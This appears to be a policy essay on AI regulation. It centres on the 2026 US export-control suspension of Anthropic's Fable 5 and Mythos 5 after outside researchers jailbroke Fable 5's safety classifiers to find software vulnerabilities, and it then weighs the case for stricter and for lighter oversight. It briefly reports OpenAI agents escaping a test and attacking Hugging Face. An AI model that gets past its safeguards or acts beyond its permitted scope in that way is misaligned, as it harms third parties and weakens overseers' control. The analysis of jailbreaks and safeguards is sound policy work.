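Brundage and colleagues recommend combining scheduled audits with extra reviews after events such as a major release or a serious incident. Lawmakers could review thresholds the same way. If a model below the compute threshold turned out to have dangerous hacking abilities, that discovery could automatically start a review of the threshold, even if the next scheduled one was a year away.

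## The 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad, to force Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. The government had no threshold, expiry date or review procedure written for this purpose. The department withdrew the controls on the models after 18 days.

### From release to shutdown

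On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, but filters known as classifiers passed requests about hacking or risky biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic lifted the hacking safeguards on Mythos 5 and gave it only to selected organisations that defend important software. In its launch post, Anthropic reported that over 1,000 hours of testing in a public bounty programme had produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It also disclosed that UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test.

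Within three days, the government learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. On Friday 12 June, senior officials called Anthropic and urged it to withdraw the model. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that officials had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but did not promise to withdraw the model.

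At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before it could give any foreign national access to either model, including people inside the United States and its own employees. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Freifeld and Shepardson) reports that the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

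### How access returned

On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 remained unavailable until 1 July, the day after the Commerce Department withdrew all the controls.

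By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it was over 99 percent successful against the reported technique. Anthropic also says that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but the post doesn't include CAISI's results.

Anthropic also made commitments. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three from Lutnick's final letter: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones, and to report malicious activity. In its own, longer list, Anthropic promised officials early access to powerful models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

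Lutnick can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks its commitments. But neither list has a published deadline or measure of success, so outsiders can't tell what would count as a breach. Anthropic had just filed confidentially for a share listing, which gave it a reason to settle quickly, so its agreement is weak evidence that it accepted the government's case.

### What each side claimed

| Question | Government's account | Anthropic's account |
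|---|---|---|
| How serious was the jailbreak? | It made a "cyber weapon" usable | It was narrow and exposed minor flaws that other models could also find |
| Did the company refuse to fix it? | Yes, after hours of requests | No. The first call gave no details and asked it to pull Fable 5 within 90 minutes |
| Had a China-linked group used Mythos? | Officials suspected so, according to an unnamed source | Nobody raised this in the talks |
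| Was the order linked to the Pentagon dispute? | No | It called the order a "misunderstanding" |

Much of the government's account comes from a public statement by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, which Albergotti (2026) summarises in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites an unnamed source close to Anthropic for the 90-minute deadline. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the stronger model's full hacking abilities.

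Anthropic published more evidence than the government did. It named eight models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, that produced the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5 had in Amazon's report. Anthropic was testing a claim made in its own defence, but a rival or a government laboratory with the report could repeat the test. The government published neither the NSA's view nor any test of its own. Lutnick's first letter, which became public only because Bloomberg obtained it, cited a risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence but gave no supporting facts.

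Congress learned little more in July. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, testified that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). When asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was CAISI's job. If CAISI assessed the jailbreak before 12 June, its findings would be the most useful missing evidence, because Anthropic says CAISI later praised the safeguards that Amazon had bypassed.

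### The legal basis

The June letter was an "is informed" letter, which lets the department privately tell one company that it needs a licence, effective immediately. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds for the letter: a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation against diversion to military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

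Neither ground fits well. People who use a model online never receive its weights, and the bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that existing law did not cover it. The regulation also concerns particular countries, while the order also covered Britons and Canadians.

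Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, nevertheless considered the legal framework "facially plausible". A model's answers could count as controlled technology if they contained information needed for a cyberattack. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the letter restricted the models themselves and didn't identify any such answers. On 23 June, a customer, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court to strike down the order. The department withdrew the order a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide, so the next company to receive such a letter may face the same legal uncertainty.

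### What the suspension cost

Legion, a start-up that builds AI tools for lawyers, said that each day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive, according to TechSpot. Legion made this claim as a litigant, Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and Opus 4.8 was still available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised larger firms to find every internal tool and automated process that might call either model, then block or reroute it.

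The harm to security may have been greater. About 200 firms had been using Mythos models to find and fix software flaws. The policy researcher Helen Toner said in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) that export control was "very poorly suited" to the government's aim, because it cut off allies just when they were supposed to be using the model for cyber defence. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI.

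Anthropic warned that the new classifier would flag more harmless coding and debugging requests, but didn't say in its announcement how many more. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards intervened in less than 5 percent of sessions. The testing company Artificial Analysis, which tried the model before launch, found that it fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8 percent of tasks, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

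The only available figures come from informal tests. The blog Rentier Digital found that 69 percent of its requests went to Opus 4.8, and another tester, BridgeMind, had 9 of 12 debugging tasks rerouted. With only 12 tasks, BridgeMind's true rate could be from about 43 to 95 percent. Both tests also focused on the kind of work the classifier was most likely to catch, so they are weak evidence about ordinary sessions.

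Even a much lower rate of false alarms would affect many innocent users, because few requests are malicious. Suppose one debugging request in 1,000 is malicious, and a classifier stops 99 percent of those and 10 percent of the harmless ones. It would stop about 100 harmless requests for each malicious one. The harm is smaller if an older model answers the blocked request, as it did in Anthropic's own apps. Programs that connected directly to Fable 5 got a refusal unless their developers had set up a fallback. Anthropic said in September that its next version, Fable 5.1, produced fewer false alarms.

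### Was the order excessive?

Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* describes a fast suspension as the conservative choice, in which officials stop exports first and judge the technical merits later. There are reasonable grounds for this approach. A mistaken pause does limited damage because Anthropic can switch an online model back on, while a missed threat could do much more damage. Officials also couldn't know on the first day whether one bypass would lead to others.

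That defence justifies a suspension of a few days better than one of 18 days. If eight other models could produce the same exploit, keeping Fable 5 offline averted almost no harm from the reported technique. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also concluded that the abilities in Amazon's report were not cutting-edge. By 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had asked the government to lift the restrictions.

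The order was also poorly targeted. It left American criminals free to use Fable 5, although the jailbreak would work equally well for them. It applied to Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might have helped to fix the problem. The inclusion of Mythos 5 is hard to explain by the jailbreak, because Anthropic had already lifted that model's hacking safeguards and nobody needed to bypass them. The reported suspicion of Chinese access would explain it better, but the government has published no evidence of such access. Based on the public record, a short pause was defensible, but the rest of the suspension was excessive.

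### Would a test before release have prevented it?

Fable 5 was suspended even though officials had tested it before its release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI and private organisations spent thousands of hours in total helping to attack its safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release. No official has publicly confirmed that approval, and Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that an official said the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause.

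The test did not end with an agreed decision. President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 a week before the release, and its voluntary review process didn't exist yet. Officials had reportedly told Anthropic that Fable 5 would still be the first test case. Without an agreed standard for passing, the company could believe it had permission while officials believed they could still object.

More testing might have found Amazon's technique, but a popular model has far more users than testers, and some users will always find something new. A review before release must therefore come with a plan for responding when they do.

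### Did the government single out Anthropic?

There are good grounds for suspicion. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later found was partly retaliation. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the export controls as proof that it had been right to break with the company. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale even though it could do what Fable 5 did in Amazon's report. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked Lutnick whether his department had tested every model against the same standard.

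Other facts make a vendetta seem less likely. The warning came from one of Anthropic's investors, and the government dropped the controls within three weeks. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to approved partners at first, and OpenAI complied. Anthropic itself had described Mythos as too dangerous for general release. The security researcher Peter Girnus argued that a company that keeps presenting its product as a weapon can expect officials to believe it (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

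These facts show that officials treated the two companies unequally, but not why. They sent OpenAI a request before a full release and Anthropic a legal order after one. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process. The order therefore put pressure on every developer, not only Anthropic.

### Did a Chinese rival make the order pointless?

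On 16 June, four days after the order, China's Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2. SecureWorld's *China's GLM-5.2 Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding* argued that the release undercut the restriction because adversaries could now get similar abilities for free.

CAISI's July assessment doesn't support that claim for Mythos. It compared GLM-5.2 with Mythos Preview, the April version, which Anthropic describes as equal to or slightly weaker than Mythos 5.

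| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Gap, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 57.2% | 36 ± 3 points |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3% | 65.6% | 26 ± 8 points |

Both gaps are far too large to be due to chance. However, ExploitBench gives the model a known flaw and measures how far the model can exploit it, so it doesn't test the ability to find bugs. GLM-5.2 could be close to Mythos at finding bugs and still be far behind at exploiting them. But an attacker needs to exploit them, so restricting Mythos still kept a valuable capability from attackers.

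In at least one skill, the advantage was brief. In August, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, though it still trailed on ExploitBench (company figures in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). A restriction of this kind gains months at most. In June, an official had told Axios that the models should stay locked until the government had strengthened its own systems. That is a sensible use of the time, but taking Mythos away from private defenders for two weeks wasted some of it.

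For Fable 5, GLM-5.2 hardly matters. The models that made its suspension look pointless were already on sale when Lutnick signed the letter.

### What a defined procedure would have required

| Step | What happened | What a procedure would have required |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Tests without a published pass mark | Written criteria and a recorded decision |
| Report of a jailbreak | Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence | The report itself, shared in confidence, and the same test on rival models |
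| Request to the company | Urgent calls, with disputed accounts of what officials said | A written request with a deadline that reflects the severity |
| Order | A licence rule for all foreign nationals, without interagency review | Stated facts, the narrowest measure that would work and an expiry date |
| Challenge | Private talks and a customer's lawsuit | A hearing within days before someone who didn't sign the order |
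| Return | Terms settled in negotiation | Conditions set out in the order, and published results that include harmless requests blocked |

The third row needs a common scale of severity. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low on added ability. The companies have an interest in low scores, so officials should do the scoring themselves or have CAISI do it.

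The government could still have acted on the first evening by issuing an order that expired after 72 hours. It could then have spent the weekend running Amazon's technique on the other models, which takes much less work than a full evaluation. By Monday 15 June, officials would have known whether they had a reason to restrict GPT-5.5 as well or no good reason to keep Fable 5 offline.

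## The arguments about too little and too much regulation

The suspension of Fable 5 can support the case against too much regulation and the case against too little. People who fear too much regulation warn about officials taking products off the market by letter, as happened here. The officials also had no law setting out when to act or when to stop, which is what people who fear too little regulation complain about. A government can make both mistakes at once, for example by burdening a firm that sells hiring software while leaving the checks on a much more dangerous model to its developer.

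### The case for stricter oversight

Some of the harms that AI might cause are irreversible. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs an international scientific review of AI risks, said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. If a model like that turns out to be dangerous after its weights are public, a later law can't recall them.

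Opponents can reply that delay can also cause irreversible harm, since a patient may die a year before a new drug arrives. This is true, so the harms on each side have to be compared by size and likelihood. Holding back one model for a month delays only what that model adds to those already on sale, while an engineered epidemic could kill millions. This favours caution about the few abilities that could cause mass deaths, but it is a weak reason for caution about a chatbot that drafts letters.

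AI companies also don't pay the full cost of their accidents. Hugging Face, for example, had no part in the test from which OpenAI's agents escaped. A company worth $20 billion that could cause $100 billion of damage has a financial reason to worry about only a fifth of it, because a court can't collect more than the company owns. The usual reply is that liability law already makes companies pay, and California's suit against OpenAI shows that a state can try this without new AI rules. Liability works if a court can trace the harm to a company that can afford to pay for it. Compulsory insurance would extend liability to larger harms, but insurers have asked governments for permission to exclude AI risks. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide on those requests quickly and to require frontier companies that sell to them to have insurance that explicitly covers AI.

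A company that tests its models more carefully than its competitors can lose sales. Suppose two developers could each spend a month on extra tests. Neither loses sales to the other if both run the tests, but a developer that runs them alone loses $500 million in sales to its rival. Each will then be tempted to skip the tests, even if both would prefer that everyone ran them. A rule requiring both to run the tests removes that temptation. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 accounts for this pressure by letting the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

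Seth and Sankarapu argue that governments face the same pressure, because the rush to release, competition between countries and the convenience of simple tests all favor evidence that is easy to produce over deeper checks. Their example is California, where SB 53 replaced SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The new law dropped the old bill's outside safety checks and its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. Seth and Sankarapu also say it dropped civil penalties, but SB 53 kept penalties of up to $1 million.

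Defenders of the market reply that competition rewards safety as well. It does for faults that customers notice, but not for hidden dangers.

Lawmaking is also slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 without specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and lawmakers had to write those rules while they were already negotiating the law. Critics of regulation argue from the same history that a law that takes years to pass will mostly regulate the previous generation of models. Letting a regulator update the details would help with both complaints, but it would move decisions away from elected lawmakers.

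### What happened to voluntary promises

The case for stricter rules would be much weaker if companies reliably kept their promises without them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on commitments made to the Biden administration starting in July 2023. The average score was 53 percent, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83 percent. The average for protecting model weights from theft was only 17 percent, but the researchers scored what companies had disclosed, so a company with excellent but secret security would have scored poorly on it.

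Other promises led companies to publish documents. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Companies have a worse record on more expensive promises. In July 2023, OpenAI said it would give a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team researching how to control superintelligent AI. In May 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded the team, Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received that computing power.

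The most important change came from Anthropic in February 2026. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards weren't ready. The new version dropped that commitment. According to Time magazine, Anthropic now promises to delay training only if it believes both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

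Supporters of regulation see this as close to an admission that competition defeats caution, made by the company with the best-known promise of this kind. A more sympathetic view is that Anthropic based its 2023 promise on guesses about models that didn't exist yet, and later replaced it with something more useful. The new policy introduced the regular risk reports that METR has since criticised in detail. A law with the same trigger would have been much harder to correct.

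Both interpretations have some merit, but a promise that a company can rewrite when it becomes expensive doesn't limit the company much. SB 53 was already in force but would not have prevented the change, because it lets developers choose what their frameworks require. Companies do sometimes keep to voluntary limits that cost them money. Two months later, Anthropic withheld Mythos from the general public, although SB 53 did not require it to.

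### The case for lighter oversight

Compliance has fixed costs, which burden small firms most. A €400,000 compliance cost is 4 percent of a €10 million turnover but 0.004 percent of a €10 billion turnover. Supporters of stricter rules answer that lawmakers can exempt small firms, as California did with SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold. Such exemptions may also give small firms a reason to stay small.

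Regulation can also delay benefits. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives the example of resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Supporters of testing can respond with an example from the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. The software company Epic sold a system for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own checks, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. An independent trial would have delayed the product, but patients would have missed very little benefit. Brundage and colleagues argue that outside audits would even speed up adoption, because hospitals and banks could trust what they were buying.

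A third worry is that the largest companies will write the rules, which economists call regulatory capture. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Large developers sometimes ask for regulation, as OpenAI did in California last August, but that request doesn't fit the accusation well because SB 53's main duties fall on companies like OpenAI and spare most of their smaller rivals. Strengthening those duties would mainly burden large firms. The accusation is more convincing when applied to schemes that depend on access to officials, such as licences or the unpublished American testing framework. Capture can also produce weak rules, since companies lobby against regulation at least as readily as for it.

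Another argument against strict oversight is that if American developers have to wait for officials and Chinese developers don't, the United States will lose its lead and the world will end up using models that no Western regulator has seen. This is worth taking seriously because Chinese open-weight models are only about four to eight months behind. A 30-day review before each release would use up an eighth to a quarter of that lead in the market, though the developer could continue its research in the meantime.

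However, China regulates its own developers. Since August 2023 it has required companies to put many public chatbots through a security assessment and register them with the authorities, and DeepSeek caught up with much of the field under those rules. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's main problem was the American ban on advanced chips. That suggests such requirements affect the AI race less than access to computing power does, but it doesn't show that heavier rules, such as approval before every release, would be harmless.

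### What compliance costs

Estimates for the AI Act differ enormously, mostly because they describe different firms.

| Source | Firm or question | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 2021 | A provider of a high-risk system that follows standard business procedures | About €10,000 at most, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases |
| Center for Data Innovation, 2021 | A firm with a turnover of €10 million and one high-risk system | Up to €400,000 |
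| Commission survey, 2025 | Extra cost if official technical standards aren't ready | At least 80 percent more for 20 percent of respondents; 20 to 50 percent more for another 27 percent |

The second estimate is more than 20 times the first. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, included the cost of building a quality management system (the written procedures by which a firm checks its own products) from scratch. The Commission assumed that most firms already had such procedures. That is probably true of a medical software company but not of a four-person start-up, so each estimate may be about right for some firms. The Commission also expected no more than 5 to 15 percent of AI applications to count as high-risk, so most firms that use AI would face neither cost.

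The survey is in the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). Its respondents had joined the AI Pact, a scheme for companies that promise to prepare early for the Act, so they may take compliance more seriously than other firms. They were also predicting their costs. There may have been only 15 of them, since three and four answers out of 15 would give 20 and 26.67 percent. The Commission's staff wrote that there were "no reliable calculations" of what the Act costs businesses, because most of it hadn't yet applied.

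SB 53 seems to have no official estimate of this kind, since California's fiscal analyses mainly cover what a bill costs the state. As a rough illustration, suppose a developer needs 20 people for its framework, reports and incident monitoring, at $500,000 each per year. The total would be $10 million a year, which is 2 percent of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold and 0.05 percent for one with $20 billion. Much of this cost isn't new, because the largest developers were writing frameworks and system cards before the law required them.

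### Lessons from other industries

Studies of older rules give better evidence than forecasts, though each covers only part of the question. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janßen and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. After the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, about a third of the apps disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg examined some 27,000 websites in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). In the week after the law took effect, the sites used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers, and the supplier market became 17 percent more concentrated. This is good evidence that broad rules can favour large firms, at least at first. Neither study measured how much privacy people gained.

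Rules that start at a certain company size can discourage firms just below it from innovating. In France, many labour rules start when a firm reaches 50 employees. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), by Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen, showed that firms just below that line were less likely to innovate, and estimated with a model that this reduced national innovation by about 5 percent. The loss came from small improvements, and the study found no such effect on major inventions. A start-up approaching SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold may react similarly, although a company growing that fast has strong reasons to keep growing.

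Medical devices are a closer comparison because the American regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), tests companies' claims before sale. Ariel Stern found in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) that the first company to bring a new type of high-risk device to the FDA waited about seven months, or 34 percent, longer for approval than the next one did. The novelty of the technology explained little of this delay. Approvals became faster once the FDA published clear guidelines. This is an argument for publishing the criteria for AI tests, which would reduce delays without weakening oversight.

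In *Regulating the Innovators*, Parker Rogers studied what happened when the FDA relaxed its rules for some types of medical device. Companies, especially small ones, introduced more new products, and deaths and serious injuries didn't measurably rise. Harm fell for some devices, perhaps because losing the protection of FDA approval left companies more exposed to lawsuits. The result supports lighter rules where injuries are visible and victims can sue, but an AI-assisted epidemic meets neither condition.

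Weak oversight can also be expensive for the industry it was meant to help. American aviation officials let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people, the United States grounded the aircraft for 20 months. Brundage and colleagues conclude that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply. AI regulators don't have the decades of accidents that informed the rules in those fields.

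### Why Europe delayed its own rules

The EU has already loosened part of its AI law by delaying the rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring software. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. The part on AI became the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

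The official reasons are practical. Companies were supposed to prove compliance by following technical standards, but the European standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline. Many member states were also late in naming the authorities that would supervise the rules. Lawmakers concluded that firms faced a heavier burden than expected. The Commission also makes a broader political argument, citing Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness for the view that accumulated rules had sometimes held the economy back.

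The delay was reasonable, because a company can't sensibly pay for an inspection that no authority is ready to carry out. But the failure was in implementing the law, and we can learn little from it about whether the rules were too strict.

The Commission's economic evidence is weaker. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) promised savings of up to €5 billion by 2029 from the whole digital package. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) objected that the Commission had published no full impact assessment and had counted savings without costs. Its best example was a plan to stop requiring some companies to register systems they had judged not to be high-risk. The plan would have saved €100 per company, or €148,500 a year across Europe, but made it harder for authorities to find companies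 that had judged wrongly. The paper also questioned whether looser rules would help European firms much in markets that American companies dominate.

Lawmakers accepted some of these objections. The final law keeps a simpler registration duty and a softer version of companies' duty to train staff in using AI. The Commission had wanted to replace the training duty with government encouragement, which it claimed would save about €223 million a year. Because part of the duty remains, the savings will be smaller. Parliament and the member states also used the package to tighten the Act by banning AI systems made to produce sexual images of people without their consent. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the duties on general-purpose models didn't change, so the Omnibus did not relax oversight of frontier developers.

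### One national law or fifty state laws

In the United States, much of the argument is about who should regulate. A federal law can override state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the decision remains with Congress and the courts.

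Supporters of preemption argue that developers offer the same model in every state and can't reasonably follow 50 sets of rules. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025. Supporters also object on democratic grounds that a company that can't build a separate model for California will follow California's rules everywhere, including in states whose voters never chose them. Opponents, who have included 40 state attorneys general from both parties, reply that Congress has passed no comparable law, so overriding the states first would leave nothing in place. They also value the chance to compare different rules. Other states can learn, for example, from the weaknesses in California's definition of an incident.

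State laws on frontier safety conflict less than one might expect from the number of bills. Only about 100 of those bills and resolutions passed, and most had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. New York copied most of California's wording, and a company can meet both states' deadlines for reporting incidents by meeting New York's, which is shorter. A true conflict would arise if one state required what another prohibited. California's SB 53 also lets the state accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own. The complaint about a patchwork is stronger for hiring tools and chatbots, where states define the same terms differently and small firms have to read every state's version.

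How much state law a national law should override depends on what it provides in return. The July text of the FRONTIER Act limited state law but included audits and emergency powers that no state has, while the 2025 ban included nothing comparable for the states.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem behind most of these disputes. AI abilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Officials may impose ineffective or harmful rules if they act early, but waiting for proof may leave people unprotected. Their review recommends no policy, so neither side can cite it as an endorsement.

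The review shows how quickly evidence goes out of date. It covers research published before December 2025, when AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour. It judged that models lacked the abilities needed to escape human control so completely that people would have no clear way to regain it. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. People regained control, so the attack doesn't contradict that judgement, but an official who had read the review as a reason to wait would have had little warning.

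Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding proof before any regulation favours inaction. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades calling for more research while people died. The problem is worse when the companies under suspicion hold most of the evidence, because the proof may never appear unless they are required to disclose it. The researchers therefore want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements for reporting and outside access.

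Opponents can reply that "we need rules in order to learn whether we need rules" would justify regulating anything, and that disclosure duties tend to grow into heavier requirements. The first objection is weaker if the duty is light and easy to repeal. The standard of proof should rise with how burdensome a rule is and how hard it is to undo. Requiring an incident report that takes two days to write needs much less justification than banning open-weight models. The same standard should apply to removing rules. Europe also acted on poor evidence when it postponed its high-risk requirements before anyone could measure their burdens or benefits.

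Waiting for more evidence before regulating AI can leave a government without incident reports, as may have happened in California. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because he thought the bill wasn't based on enough evidence about AI systems and their risks. The state commissioned an expert report and passed the milder SB 53 a year later. SB 1047 would have required developers to report some incidents in which a model acted without a user's request and increased the risk of serious harm, even if nobody was hurt. California might therefore have received a report about the Hugging Face attack. But SB 1047 would also have required audits in a field with very few qualified auditors, and nobody knows what those audits would have cost or prevented.

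### Resilience as an alternative

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan reject the choice between stopping AI and leaving it alone. They consider advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will adapt slowly, which will limit how fast AI changes society. They think many AI executives and many of the industry's fiercest critics make the same mistake of treating the model as the only thing that matters. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks.

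Kapoor and Narayanan had made the practical argument earlier, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. It compares efforts to stop the spread of powerful AI with efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Nuclear controls could work because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, they say, and rivals can match the leading models within months. A government that relied on restriction would have to keep extending it, first to open-weight models and then perhaps to ordinary online access. If a technical advance then made powerful models cheap to train, a society that had prepared no other defence would be in serious trouble.

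They want governments to focus on protecting possible victims and stopping the later steps of an attack. Schools, hospitals and power companies would get help finding their own security flaws. Laboratories that make DNA to order would screen their orders, which helps against a biological attack whether or not the attacker used AI. Their precedent is software that automatically searches programs for flaws. For years it has found flaws on a scale no person could match, and defenders have benefited greatly even though anyone can download it. They admit that early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage before defences caught up.

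That admission leads to the main objection, which is that a hospital may need years to replace old equipment, while models gain new hacking abilities in months. Restrictions can give defenders time, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a review before release could help with this. They therefore disagree with moderate supporters of regulation less than it seems. They object mainly to measures they call extraordinary, which act before any harm has occurred, restrict people other than the wrongdoer and bypass normal lawmaking. The export-control order against Anthropic in June had all three features. SB 53 restricts developers before harm occurs, but only lightly, and a legislature passed it.

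Another objection is that the hospital or the taxpayer will have to pay for the hospital's new equipment unless the government charges AI developers for it. Kapoor and Narayanan count it as an advantage that resilience puts no costs on AI companies. They concede that resilience requires Congress and many agencies to cooperate, which American government does badly. Resilience is therefore a weak substitute for oversight in the short run. It is still worth doing under almost any view of the risk, because criminals will get capable open-weight models whatever a regulator decides about the next closed one.

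### Disputes about facts and disputes about values

More research could narrow some of these disagreements, such as the one in the last row of the table about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Kapoor and colleagues had frontier agents write research papers on open-ended questions, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. METR found evidence that AI was substantially speeding up research at Anthropic. Both findings can be true, because it is easier for AI to help a skilled researcher work faster than to do the research alone.

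| Question of fact | Evidence so far | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| How much does compliance cost a small AI firm? | Estimates from about €10,000 to €400,000 | Firms' actual accounts once the high-risk rules apply |
| How long can a restriction keep an ability from attackers? | Open-weight models trail by roughly four to eight months | The same tests on each new open-weight model, and records of real attacks |
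| Do companies keep costly promises under competition? | Mixed, with several retreats | A record of every change to companies' safety frameworks and the reasons given |
| How close is AI to doing AI research by itself? | Rejected papers, but faster research with people in charge | Repeated trials on open-ended research with new models |

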